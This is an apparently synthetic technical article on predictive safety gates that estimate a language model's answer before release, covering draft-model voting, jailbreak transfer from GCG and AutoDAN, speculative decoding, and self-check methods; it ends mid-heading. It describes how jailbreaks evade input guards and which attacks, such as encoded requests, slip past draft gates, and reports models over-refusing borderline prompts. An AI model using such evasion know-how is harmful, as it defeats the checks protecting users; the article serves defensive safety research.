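# Safety gates that predict a language model's answer before it is given

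## What a predictive gate is and why the prompt alone is not enough

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails, and people write prompts called jailbreaks to make it fail. Companies therefore add separate safety checks, most of which read either the user's request (the prompt) or the model's finished answer. A predictive gate instead estimates what the model it protects, called the target model, would answer, and uses that estimate to decide whether to let it answer.

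A predictive gate is attractive because it can act before the model answers. The prompt is available immediately but doesn't show how the model will respond, which is certain only once the answer arrives.

### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides this work into two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next step, until a special token marks the end. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains that prefill handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Prefill also stores intermediate results that speed up the later steps.

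At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, the same prompt can get a different answer each time. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

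p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 thus has a probability of 0.36.

Safety checks run at different points in this sequence. An input guard is a classifier that takes only the prompt as input, so it can run before prefill. An output guard takes both the prompt and the finished answer, so it can run only after the end token. A predictive gate uses evidence about the answer to decide before the model starts generating it, or after the first few tokens at the latest.

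Input guards save computation because the target model never has to run on a request they block, but they miss many harmful prompts. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, on jailbreaks that an automated attack called AutoDAN had written against Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The classifier detected 71.6% of them from the prompt alone. Both Llama models date from 2024 and this is only one attack, so the result may not apply to input guards in general, but predictive gates are meant to close this sort of gap. In one of the study's examples, Llama Guard 2 passed a prompt about a fake news story that would cause panic, and the target model gave instructions for writing one, including invented statistics. The same classifier can correctly flag such an exchange when it is also given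 the answer.

### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

A prompt and its answer can each be harmful or harmless, and Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) counted all four combinations in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence at several levels of severity. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off, and annotators labelled the prompts and answers independently.

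| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt (854) | 745 | 109 |
| Harmless prompt (396) | 364 | 32 |

The large majority of harmful prompts got safe answers. For instance, a request for help with an article about carrying out a mass shooting got a stock refusal. Another 109 harmful prompts got harmful answers. Some harmless prompts also got harmful answers. One was a single sentence stating that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument of early modern Europe. The model's answer confirmed this and described how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, which the annotators rated as violence of medium severity.

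A guard that blocked every prompt with a harmful label would have stopped 854 requests, of which 12.8% led to a harmful answer. It would have missed 32 of the 141 harmful answers, 29 of them at the lowest harmful level, three at the middle level and none at the top. In this sample, then, the bigger problem with judging the prompt alone is that it would have blocked 745 requests that led to safe answers.

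When a guard blocks a request that the model would have refused, the user loses any explanation or safe alternative the model would have offered. A bare refusal offers neither, but most answers were better than that. Hu and colleagues' annotators gave 91.8% of the answers to harmful prompts the top mark for relevance, which for a refusal means that it included an explanation and a safe alternative.

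The prompts in that study were balanced by severity, so the counts don't show how often each case arises in ordinary use. They also cover only conversation. When a model operates a computer, a harmless request can lead to much worse outcomes. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) collects ordinary instructions that lead such agents to cause damage, such as an instruction to delete anything that isn't the final output.

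A second study, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), put about 6,000 prompts to seven small to medium-sized open-weight models and had a language model label the 41,944 resulting prompt-answer pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. Part of this gap comes from the choice of prompts. Roughly five in six of the malicious ones came from collections of prompt injections, texts that try to override a system's instructions, and many of those do not ask for anything harmful.

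Comparing models avoids this problem. Of the 509 prompts that at least one model answered harmfully, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a request for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps, so any single label on the prompt would be wrong for one of them.

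### The quantity a gate estimates

What a predictive gate tries to estimate is the expected harm of the answer:

R(x) = E[J(x, y)], with y drawn from the target model's answers to x

Here x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, and J is the safety judge's verdict on that answer, either 1 for harmful or 0 for safe. The judge is the classifier or model that labels answers. E is the expected value, the average over all the answers the target model might give, each weighted by its probability. Because the verdict is either 1 or 0, R(x) is the probability that the answer will be harmful.

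Take the prompt "How do I get into a phone without the passcode?" and suppose that the target model has only ten possible answers, with these invented probabilities:

| Possible answer | Probability | J | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Says to contact the maker with proof of purchase | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to erase and reset one's own phone | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks whose phone it is | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
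| Suggests a repair shop | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to restore a backup | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why phones lock | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives steps for unlocking a stolen phone | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Explains how to read a partner's messages unnoticed | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Lists tricks for spying out a passcode | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The products add up to R(x) = 0.12. A gate that blocks whenever its estimate exceeds 0.10 would stop this request, and one with a threshold of 0.20 would let it through. The most likely answer is a refusal, so anyone who tried the prompt once under greedy decoding would see the refusal and conclude that the prompt was safe. But ten independent random draws would include at least one harmful answer about 72% of the time.

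Real models have far too many possible answers for such a table, so researchers approximate. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, follow only the most probable tokens at each step, judge the resulting answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. This gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, since the branches they drop may also lead to harmful answers. On 100 harmful requests, greedy decoding produced no harmful answer from any of the four models they tested, but the lower bound was 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models.

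*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully in a single greedy attempt, but 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer when each request was sampled 10,000 times. A gate that relies on a few trial answers can therefore miss the risk. If R(x), the probability of a harmful answer, is one in ten thousand, a set of ten trial answers will include a harmful one only about once in a thousand checks. Whether this risk matters depends on traffic, since a million such requests would yield about a hundred harmful answers.

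In the formula, R depends only on x when the target model and its settings are fixed. A classifier that reads only prompts could therefore learn R in principle, given enough examples of how that model answers. Judging the prompt alone falls short in practice because an ordinary input guard is trained to recognize dangerous requests and has no information about the model that will answer them. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts together with answers, then withheld the answers at test time. Four of the five still picked up a useful signal, but more than half of what they would have blocked was safe. With the answers restored, that share fell to around 40%. Classifiers trained only on prompts might do better, but the study did not test any.

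Any error by the judge J also carries over into the estimate. Some harmful answers are hard to recognise. *AERIC* (2026) describes answers that stay polite and supportive while they drift towards encouraging self-harm or giving unsafe medical advice. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, it found 92% of the harmful labels in prompts but only 48% of those in answers, and most of the answers it flagged were false positives. Human annotators also disagree. In Mishra and colleagues' study, one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 exchanges as harmful, and the other marked 103 of the same exchanges.

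Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, takes the highest of 13 scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier, one for each category of harm. With such a judge, R(x) is an average severity rather than a probability, so a threshold chosen for one kind of judge does not carry over to the other.

### What it means to commit

A gate has to decide before the system commits to the answer. "Commit" can mean several things, one of which is using computing resources. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for software developers, describes a default mode in which an input check runs alongside the model. This saves time, but the model may already have consumed tokens or used tools by the time the check flags a problem. In the blocking mode, the model does not start until the check has finished.

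Committing can also mean showing text to the user. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two options for answers that appear piece by piece. The system can hold each piece back until a scan clears it, or show it immediately and scan in the background, in which case the user may see harmful text before the scan detects it.

For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a mail program or a file system, the commitment that matters is the action, because nobody can recall an e-mail once it has gone out. Microsoft lets developers of agents check the tool call, which is the action an agent proposes, as well as the user's input, the tool's response and the final output. When a system generates text but hides it from the reader, it wastes only the computing used to produce that text. A gate that waits for the first few tokens of an answer may therefore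 be early enough to protect a reader, although the system has already run prefill.

### Where the estimate comes from

Gates differ mainly in their evidence about the coming answer, which can come from five sources. A draft model, much smaller than the target, can write trial answers that the judge reads and the user never sees. The target model can outline its answer, and the judge can inspect the outline before the target writes the full text. The target can also predict how it would respond to the prompt, which researchers call self-prediction. A probe, a small classifier, can predict what kind of answer is likely from the target's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model holds at each layer and token position while it processes text. Finally, the judge can read the first few tokens of the real answer and predict the rest.

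The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. For example, *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reads hidden states, but only after the model has produced its first token.

### How to measure a gate's errors

Suppose a gate receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. It lets 20 of the harmful requests through, so its miss rate is 20%. It blocks 18 of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate is 2%. Llama Guard 2's detection rate of 71.6% means a miss rate of 28.4%.

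The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. If all 100 harmful requests were attacks, and the target model refused 15 of the 20 that got past the gate, five succeeded and the rate is 5%. A miss rate and an attack success rate are therefore not comparable, even for the same system. The word "harmful" can also be misleading. Cai and colleagues count every jailbreak that passes the guard as a failure, whatever the target model then answers. A gate that correctly predicted a refusal and let the prompt through would score badly on that count, even though no harmful answer reached the user.

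A gate with a low false positive rate can still wrongly block many users, because harmful requests are rare in most services. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests will include 100 harmful ones. The gate above will block 80 of those and 1,998 harmless requests, so 96% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

Moving a gate's threshold to catch more attacks also blocks more harmless requests, and a gate that blocks everything misses no attacks. A figure for attacks therefore means little without one for harmless requests. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) reports both for a defence that asks a model to review its own response. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the defence cut the success rate of requests for malicious software from 91% to 42%. It also refused 72% of a set of harmless questions about everyday physics, none of which the unprotected model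 had refused.

Calibration is the agreement between a gate's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a gate assigns a risk of 0.2 to each of 50 requests, about 10 of them should lead to harmful answers when the target model is allowed to respond. If 25 do, the gate understates the risk, and a threshold of 0.3 will let through requests whose actual risk is 0.5. Good calibration alone does not make a gate useful. If 4% of all answers are harmful, a gate that assigns 0.04 to every request is perfectly calibrated but does not separate riskier requests from safer ones.

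## Judging drafts written by a much smaller model

A small language model takes little compute to run, so a gate can have one answer the user's prompt several times and inspect the results before the target model starts. Cai and colleagues built such a gate and tested it with three target models. Their two main draft models have 125 million and 135 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and even the smallest target is about a hundred times that size. The drafts are far worse than the target's answers, but a prompt that draws a harmful answer from a large model will often draw one from a small model too, and the gate depends only on that similarity.

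### From drafts to a decision

The draft model first writes b answers to the prompt. An output guard (Llama Guard 2 in the study) reads each draft together with the prompt and labels it 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The gate then averages the labels ℓ and compares the result with a threshold τ:

block if (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_b) / b > τ

If the gate blocks, the user receives a refusal and the target model never runs. Otherwise the target model answers, and no other guard checks its answer.

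The gate also treats a refusal by the draft model as a sign of a harmful prompt, so a request can fail the vote whether the drafts comply with it or refuse it. The expected harm R(x), by contrast, counts a refusal as zero. The choice of draft model therefore needs care, because a small model that refuses too readily pushes harmless requests towards the threshold.

Cai and colleagues' main setting is 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15. Three unsafe drafts out of 20 give a share of exactly 0.15, which does not exceed the threshold, so a block needs at least four. If the drafts were independent random draws, each with probability s of an unsafe label, the chance of a block would follow from the binomial distribution:

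P(block) = the sum, for k from 4 to 20, of C(20, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of 20. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that blocks the request if any draft is unsafe, and a looser one that blocks it only if most drafts are unsafe.

| Chance that one draft is unsafe (s) | One of 20 blocks (τ = 0) | Four of 20 block (τ = 0.15) | Eleven of 20 block (τ = 0.5) |
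|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 88% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% | 0.06% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 41% |

A harmless prompt that draws an unsafe label on one draft in a hundred would be blocked 18% of the time under the strict rule and almost never under the four-vote rule. But the four-vote rule would miss 87% of attacks that affect only one draft in ten. Cai and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied the threshold. Raising τ led to more missed attacks and fewer blocked harmless prompts, with misses levelling off above about 0.5. With τ = 0, accuracy on harmless prompts fell as they added drafts, so harmless prompts must sometimes produce an unsafe label, even though they describe any non-zero share of unsafe drafts as a strong indicator of malicious intent.

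The drafts in the study are not independent, as was assumed in the table. Cai and colleagues produced them with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the b most probable after each step, combined with some random sampling. Answers produced this way tend to share their opening and differ in details, so if one is unsafe, the others probably are too.

Under a standard formula for correlated samples, b drafts carry about as much information as b / (1 + (b − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the labels of any two drafts. With ρ = 0.5, 20 drafts are equivalent to about two independent ones. At ρ = 1, all the drafts get the same label, so a prompt with s = 20% is blocked 20% of the time, compared with 59% for 20 independent drafts. A prompt with s = 50% is blocked half the time instead of nearly always. The study does not report ρ, but at every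 threshold above zero, going from 5 drafts to 35 barely changed the miss rate, as one would expect if the extra drafts were near-copies.

Because beam search looks for the most probable answers, the 20 it returns may also leave out a harmful answer that the draft model would give only occasionally.

### Why attacks on large models affect small ones

Researchers call a jailbreak transferable if it was written for one model and also works on another. Attackers have long prepared prompts on a model they can run themselves and then sent them to a commercial one. Cai and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether attacks on large models also work on small ones.

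Cai and colleagues began with 50 harmful intents, such as designing a phishing email or distributing counterfeit money, and ran three attack programs against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Phi-3-medium. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly swaps them, guided by the target model's gradients, to make a compliant answer more likely. AutoDAN mutates and recombines jailbreak texts that people wrote. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt after each attempt. The researchers kept the prompts from every round of revision, about 30,000 in all. This collection is less varied than 30,000 separately written prompts would be, because it comes from 450 attack runs (50 intents, three programs, three targets), with an average of 67 versions per run. Six small models, the largest with a billion parameters, then wrote 4.23 million answers for Llama Guard 2 to label.

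Transfer rates depended heavily on the attack. GCG prompts reached 0.88 on the most susceptible small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. AutoDAN prompts peaked at 0.53, and most pairs of models stayed below 0.2. Some AutoDAN prompts written for Phi-3-medium hardly transferred. The paper gives no transfer rates for PAIR.

These rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in two ways. Its formula divides the number of intents for which both models gave an unsafe answer by the total number of intents, while an appendix describes the share of successful jailbreaks that also work on the small model. Suppose an attack succeeds on the large model for 30 of 50 intents, and the small model also gives unsafe answers for 24 of those 30. The formula gives 0.48 and the appendix's description gives 0.80. If the researchers used the formula, a low figure for AutoDAN could partly mean that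 AutoDAN often failed on the large model.

GCG's transfer rate was also high from the early rounds of revision and did not rise in later ones. The plain harmful request inside the prompt may therefore be enough to cause the small models' reaction, with little contribution from the optimised string. Other evidence makes this plausible. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. Without any jailbreak, 37.3% of the models gave harmful answers to over half of a set of direct harmful requests. Under 12 kinds of attack, 61% of the models had an average attack success rate above 40%.

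That study found that a small model's resistance depends more on its training than on its size. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models resisted comparatively well. Cai and colleagues' results show the same pattern: SmolLM-135M was among the most susceptible models, while its successor of the same size, SmolLM2-135M, was much less susceptible. Replacing the draft model with a newer and safer version could therefore weaken the gate, unless the new model's refusals compensated for the loss.

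Transfer rates also varied with the subject of the request. They were often above 0.6 for prompts about hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and generally lower for those about cyberbullying, drugs and fraud. Some of these categories are tiny; drugs, for example, account for only two of the 50 intents.

A draft model might work better if it resembled the target more closely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. They ran 10,000 ordinary prompts through each model, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours by hidden state, and rated two models as more similar the more neighbours they shared. They then tested how well the average harmfulness of ten answers from one model predicted whether the other would give at least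 one clearly harmful answer in ten. It predicted this well for all highly similar pairs, but only for some dissimilar ones.

Angell, Brinkmann and He showed that training can also make one model more like another, which helps jailbreaks carry over between them. They trained models on another model's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions, mixed with the trained model's own refusals of harmful ones. The training data included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests. A gate's developers could train a draft model in the same way, using the target's everyday answers. Cai and colleagues used small models without further training, so the benefit for a gate remains untested, and the same training gives attackers a better model to practise on.

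Attacks that transfer only some of the time can still be detected if they leave a pattern that ordinary prompts do not. Cai and colleagues measured the share of each prompt's 20 drafts that were unsafe, for GCG prompts and for everyday questions from the Just-Eval benchmark. The share was zero for almost all the everyday questions. For the GCG prompts it spread over the whole range, and some of them also had a share of zero. The separation is clear, but GCG is the attack that transfers best, and the paper shows no such comparison for AutoDAN.

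### How well the gate detects attacks

With OPT-125M as the draft model, the gate reduced the miss rate by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the target's finished answer. With SmolLM-135M, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 29.0% and 13.9%. These averages cover only GCG and AutoDAN.

Performance was very uneven around the averages. Compared with the input guard, OPT-125M's reduction was 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN, and the standard deviation of 32.9 is as large as the mean. Compared with the output guard, the mean reduction was 17.4% and the standard deviation was 44.7. No reduction can exceed 100%, and six values between 0 and 100 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 42. So if the figure covers the six combinations of two attacks and three targets, at least one reduction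 must have been negative, meaning the draft gate missed more than the output guard. Cai and colleagues report a consistent advantage over the output guard only for Llama-3.

The paper also doesn't state whether its reductions are relative or in percentage points. If an input guard missed a hypothetical 60% of GCG prompts, a relative reduction of 57% would leave a miss rate of 25.8%, while a reduction of 57 points would leave 3%. The ambiguity matters less for AutoDAN. The input guard missed 28.4% of the AutoDAN prompts written for Llama-3. If the average reduction of 7.7% held for that model, the gate would still miss 26.2% under the relative reading or 20.7% under the percentage-point reading.

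The comparison is unfair to the output guard because the study counts every attack prompt that gets past a guard as missed, even when the model refused and the output guard was right to let the refusal through. The paper does not describe limiting the test to attacks that worked.

Suppose the target refuses 60 of 100 attacks and answers 40 harmfully, and the output guard catches 36 of those 40. Only four harmful answers reach the user, but the guard's miss rate is 64% because the 60 refusals also count as misses. A draft gate that blocks 70 of the 100 prompts has a miss rate of 30%. If the target would answer 40% of the remaining 30 harmfully, 12 harmful answers reach the user, three times as many as with the output guard. The reported 17.4% therefore doesn't show that drafts are better evidence than the real answer. This problem doesn't affect the draft gate's advantage over the input guard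 in the same way, since neither check has seen the target's answer.

On harmless prompts, the draft gate was right 98% of the time, as was Llama Guard 2 when it read only the prompt. A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, was right 88% of the time, so it blocked about one harmless prompt in eight. In some combinations, though, that filter missed fewer attacks than the draft gate. GCG tends to produce nonsense strings that such a filter can detect, so part of the draft gate's largest gain may be on attacks that this cruder method also catches.

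The 98% figure is a little uncertain. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues write that accuracy rises with the threshold and reaches 95% at τ = 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the lower threshold of 0.15. At 95%, the gate would wrongly block two and a half times as many harmless requests as at 98%.

The harmless prompts matter more than either number. They came from Just-Eval, a benchmark covering writing, reasoning and general knowledge that also supplied the everyday questions in the transfer study. The paper mentions no separate set of prompts for choosing the threshold. The researchers also didn't test borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If the draft model refused such a question or started talking about killing, either response would count against the user.

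### What a small model's draft can reveal

A draft can bear little resemblance to the answer it stands for, as one of the study's examples shows. Given an AutoDAN prompt about a bot that automates hate speech, Llama-3-70B produced a piece of hate speech. OPT-125M produced a question about how many times the thing would try to kill it, and added that it would be the largest bot ever. Both answers count as unsafe, so the gate would be correct to flag the prompt, but nobody could tell from the draft what Llama-3 was about to write.

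The draft mostly measures whether the prompt can push a weakly protected model into unsafe text. This is useful to an operator who wants to stop attacks, but it is a poor estimate of R(x), the chance that the target model will answer harmfully, because many prompts that work on small models fail on large ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. They gave small and larger models of the same family 200 prompts from four jailbreak and harmful-request datasets. Qwen3-0.6B resisted 19.5% of the prompts, while Qwen3-8B resisted 89.5%. Llama-3.2-1B resisted 10.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B resisted 91.5%.

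The small Qwen model failed on 161 prompts and the larger one on 21. Even if all 21 were among the 161, the small model's failures would correctly predict the larger one's at most 13% of the time. For the Llama pair, the ceiling is 17 out of 179, or 9.5%. These figures come from single greedy answers rather than votes over 20 drafts, and the models are closer in size than Cai and colleagues' were. Still, a gate that blocks whenever a susceptible draft model fails will stop many requests that the target would have refused. One of the main reasons to predict the answer instead of judging the prompt was to let such requests through.

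The judge, Llama Guard 2, receives the attack prompt along with each draft, so it may label a nonsense draft unsafe because of the prompt. With 20 drafts, it has 20 chances to make this error. Pairing each attack with drafts written for an unrelated question could test how often the label stays unsafe, but Cai and colleagues report no such control. Their transfer rates rely on the same classifier, so a bias in its labels would affect both the transfer study and the gate.

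A guard's reliability can also depend on which model wrote the text it reads. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) took eight language models' answers to the same 6,795 harmful queries and counted how often an output guard changed its verdict when retrieved documents were added to or removed from the query in its input. Of the eight models, Gemma-7B's answers got the most stable verdicts from Llama Guard 2 but the least stable from another guard, GPT-oss-20B. The paper did not test drafts from a 125-million-parameter model, whose rambling text is probably unlike most of Llama Guard 2's training data, so a guard that performs well on real answers may need a separate test on drafts.

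Some attacks may not show up in a small model's drafts. CodeChameleon, for example, hides the request in code or encryption, which the target has to decode before it can comply. A draft model that cannot decode the message will write something irrelevant, and the vote will not flag it. Newer attacks insert misleading steps into the reasoning a model does before it answers, and OPT-125M does no such reasoning. The gate has not been tested against either kind of attack. All three of Cai and colleagues' target models date from 2024, and GCG and AutoDAN are older still. Cai and colleagues do consider attackers who know about the draft model, and argue that differences in vocabulary make it hard to write a prompt that affects only the target.

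### Speculative decoding

Many services already speed up a large model by running a small draft model next to it, a technique called speculative decoding. A large model normally needs one pass for every token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. So the draft model proposes a few tokens, such as five, and the large model calculates its own probabilities for all of them at once. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this usually makes generation two to three times as fast. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google uses speculative decoding in its search engine's AI Overviews, and common serving software such as vLLM supports it.

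The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the output has the same probability distribution as text generated by the target alone. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability p and the target gives it probability q, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, q/p). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the proposal and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to q − p. If it accepts every proposed token, it samples one more from the target.

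In a simplified case, an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, and the safer target model gives it 0.1. When the draft model proposes "Sure", the system accepts it with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the answer begins with "Sure" in 0.8 × 0.125 = 10% of cases. The system replaces every rejected "Sure" with "Sorry" and always accepts a proposed "Sorry". The final probabilities are therefore 0.1 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "Sorry", the same as the target model's.

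The draft model's poor safety therefore does not affect the answer. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested this for greedy decoding with Llama and Qwen models on four safety benchmarks. It found no detectable difference from the target model working alone, even when the draft models were deliberately adversarial. The margin for counting two results as equivalent was three percentage points.

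Some systems relax the rule to gain more speed, for example by adding a constant ε to the acceptance probability. With ε = 0.3 in the example, the system accepts "Sure" with probability 0.425 instead of 0.125, and the answer begins with "Sure" in 34% of cases instead of 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed methods over a range of settings. Based on their averages, the jailbreak success rate rose from 10.5% to about 26% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.5% to about 34% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93% to about 90% and from 82% to about 79%, so a developer who checked only that test could easily miss the loss of safety. Most of the harm came from the first tokens of the answer. Applying the exact rule to those tokens and the relaxed rule to the rest cut attack success by up to 92.4% and kept almost all of the speed.

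In Cai and colleagues' gate, the judge reads whole drafts before the target starts, and the system then discards them. Cai and colleagues suggest that in future, a draft that passes the safety check could also speed up the answer through speculative decoding. Their best draft models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, would need replacing, because ordinary speculative decoding requires both models to share a vocabulary and these two do not share one with the targets.

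### Safety checks that use the drafts during decoding

Several recent systems take their safety signal from speculative decoding. They act while the answer is being generated, so they are not strictly gates, but they test other ways of getting information from a small model's draft.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, reverse Cai and colleagues' choice of draft model. Their small model is a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama, further trained to refuse harmful requests even after a harmful answer has begun. The system treats disagreement between the two models as a warning sign. On an ordinary question, both models start to give a helpful answer, and the system accepts most of the small model's tokens. On a jailbreak, the large model starts to comply while the small one starts to refuse, and the accepted share drops. The system calculates this share,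 called the match ratio, for every seven tokens. When the ratio is low, the system gives the small model more influence over the next tokens.

They tested the method with an attack that forces the model to begin its reply with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Attack success fell from 34.2% to 5.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 68.8% to 10.3% on Vicuna-7B. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they also tested borderline prompts, taken from the XSTest benchmark. Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of these without the defence and 20.8% with it. The defence also made decoding faster, but it lowered Llama-2-13B's mathematics score from 32.3% to 26.5%, presumably because the small model is bad at mathematics. The main experiments use models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how informative a small model's disagreement remains when the gap in ability is much wider.

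*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also steers a large model with a small one, of a billion parameters. It reports speeds of up to 1.5 times normal decoding when the method is combined with speculative decoding. In a later comparison on Qwen3-32B, the method ran at 0.61 times normal speed and refused 42% of the borderline prompts in XSTest.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model to judge the drafts. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the answer one segment at a time. The target model, Qwen3-32B, rates each segment's quality, and a small classifier attached to Qwen3-32B estimates from that model's hidden state whether the text is safe. If the safety score is too low, the system deletes the segment and inserts a reminder to check for harm. The small model then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the best safety score.

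This calculation reverses the one for the strict voting rule. If each new attempt is safe with probability p, the chance of at least one safe attempt in 20 is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, or 88% for p = 0.1. Cai and colleagues draw 20 drafts to check whether a substantial share is harmful, while Xu and colleagues draw them to find a safe one.

Average attack success across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 65% to 7%, while refusals of borderline prompts rose from 1% to 10%. The system ran about twice as fast as the target model alone on ordinary mathematics and science questions. Both parts of the repair were necessary, since attack success was 44% without the reminder and 27% with only one new attempt.

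Xu and colleagues also tried the simpler policy of ending the answer with a refusal as soon as any segment looked unsafe. Attack success fell to 1%, but the system refused 73% of the borderline prompts. With a different pair of models, from DeepSeek, it refused 64%. The classifier evidently raises many false alarms on such prompts. These do less harm in the full system, where an alarm only leads to another attempt, than in a gate that blocks the answer immediately. The 73% does not carry over to Cai and colleagues' gate, which uses a different judge and requires four unsafe drafts out of 20 rather than a single alarm. Still, the result makes their 98% on everyday questions a weak guide to how their gate would treat a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons.

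## Having the model outline its own answer and check it first

A draft from a tiny model is weak evidence of what the target model would write, so some gates get closer evidence by having the target outline its own answer first. The target serves as both the draft model and the safety judge. It writes a short preview hidden from the user, checks whether the preview breaks a safety policy, and then either answers in full or refuses.

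### Earlier methods in which a model judges its own text

The idea depends on a model's ability to recognise harm in text it has just written. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, then asked the same models whether each text was harmful. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and flagged none of its harmless ones. Llama 2 also caught 98%, but it flagged 42% of its own harmless answers when the question came before the text and 9% when the question came after.

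The researchers had picked the Llama 2 answers by hand for being explicitly harmful. They could not get the GCG attack to work, so they never tested the check on optimised attack strings. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) tested self-evaluation on such strings and found that models judging text stayed accurate on strings that defeated Llama Guard, although attacks on the self-evaluation also exist.

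Phute and colleagues' check runs on a finished answer, which makes it an output guard. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the check while the model is writing. The model generates several candidates for the next piece of its answer, each a few tokens long, extends one of them and is then prompted to judge whether the text so far is harmful. A harmless verdict scores +1 and a harmful one −1. The score is averaged over two versions of the question with the options swapped, because a model may favour one option label. The system then rewinds and explores again, preferring pieces with high scores, high probability under the model and few previous tries. A piece's score is the average over all the explored texts that begin with it, so "Robbing is" scores well if it leads to "Robbing is illegal". After enough trials, the system commits to one piece and moves on to the next.

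RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA-30B on a standard set of test conversations from 82% to 97%, with no loss of helpfulness. Like a predictive gate, it looks ahead before committing to an answer, but it steers the answer instead of blocking it. Phute and colleagues put the added generation time at 300%. They also suggested summarising an answer before judging it, which would make judging easier. In the next method, the model writes the summary before it writes the answer.

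### How Answer-Then-Check works

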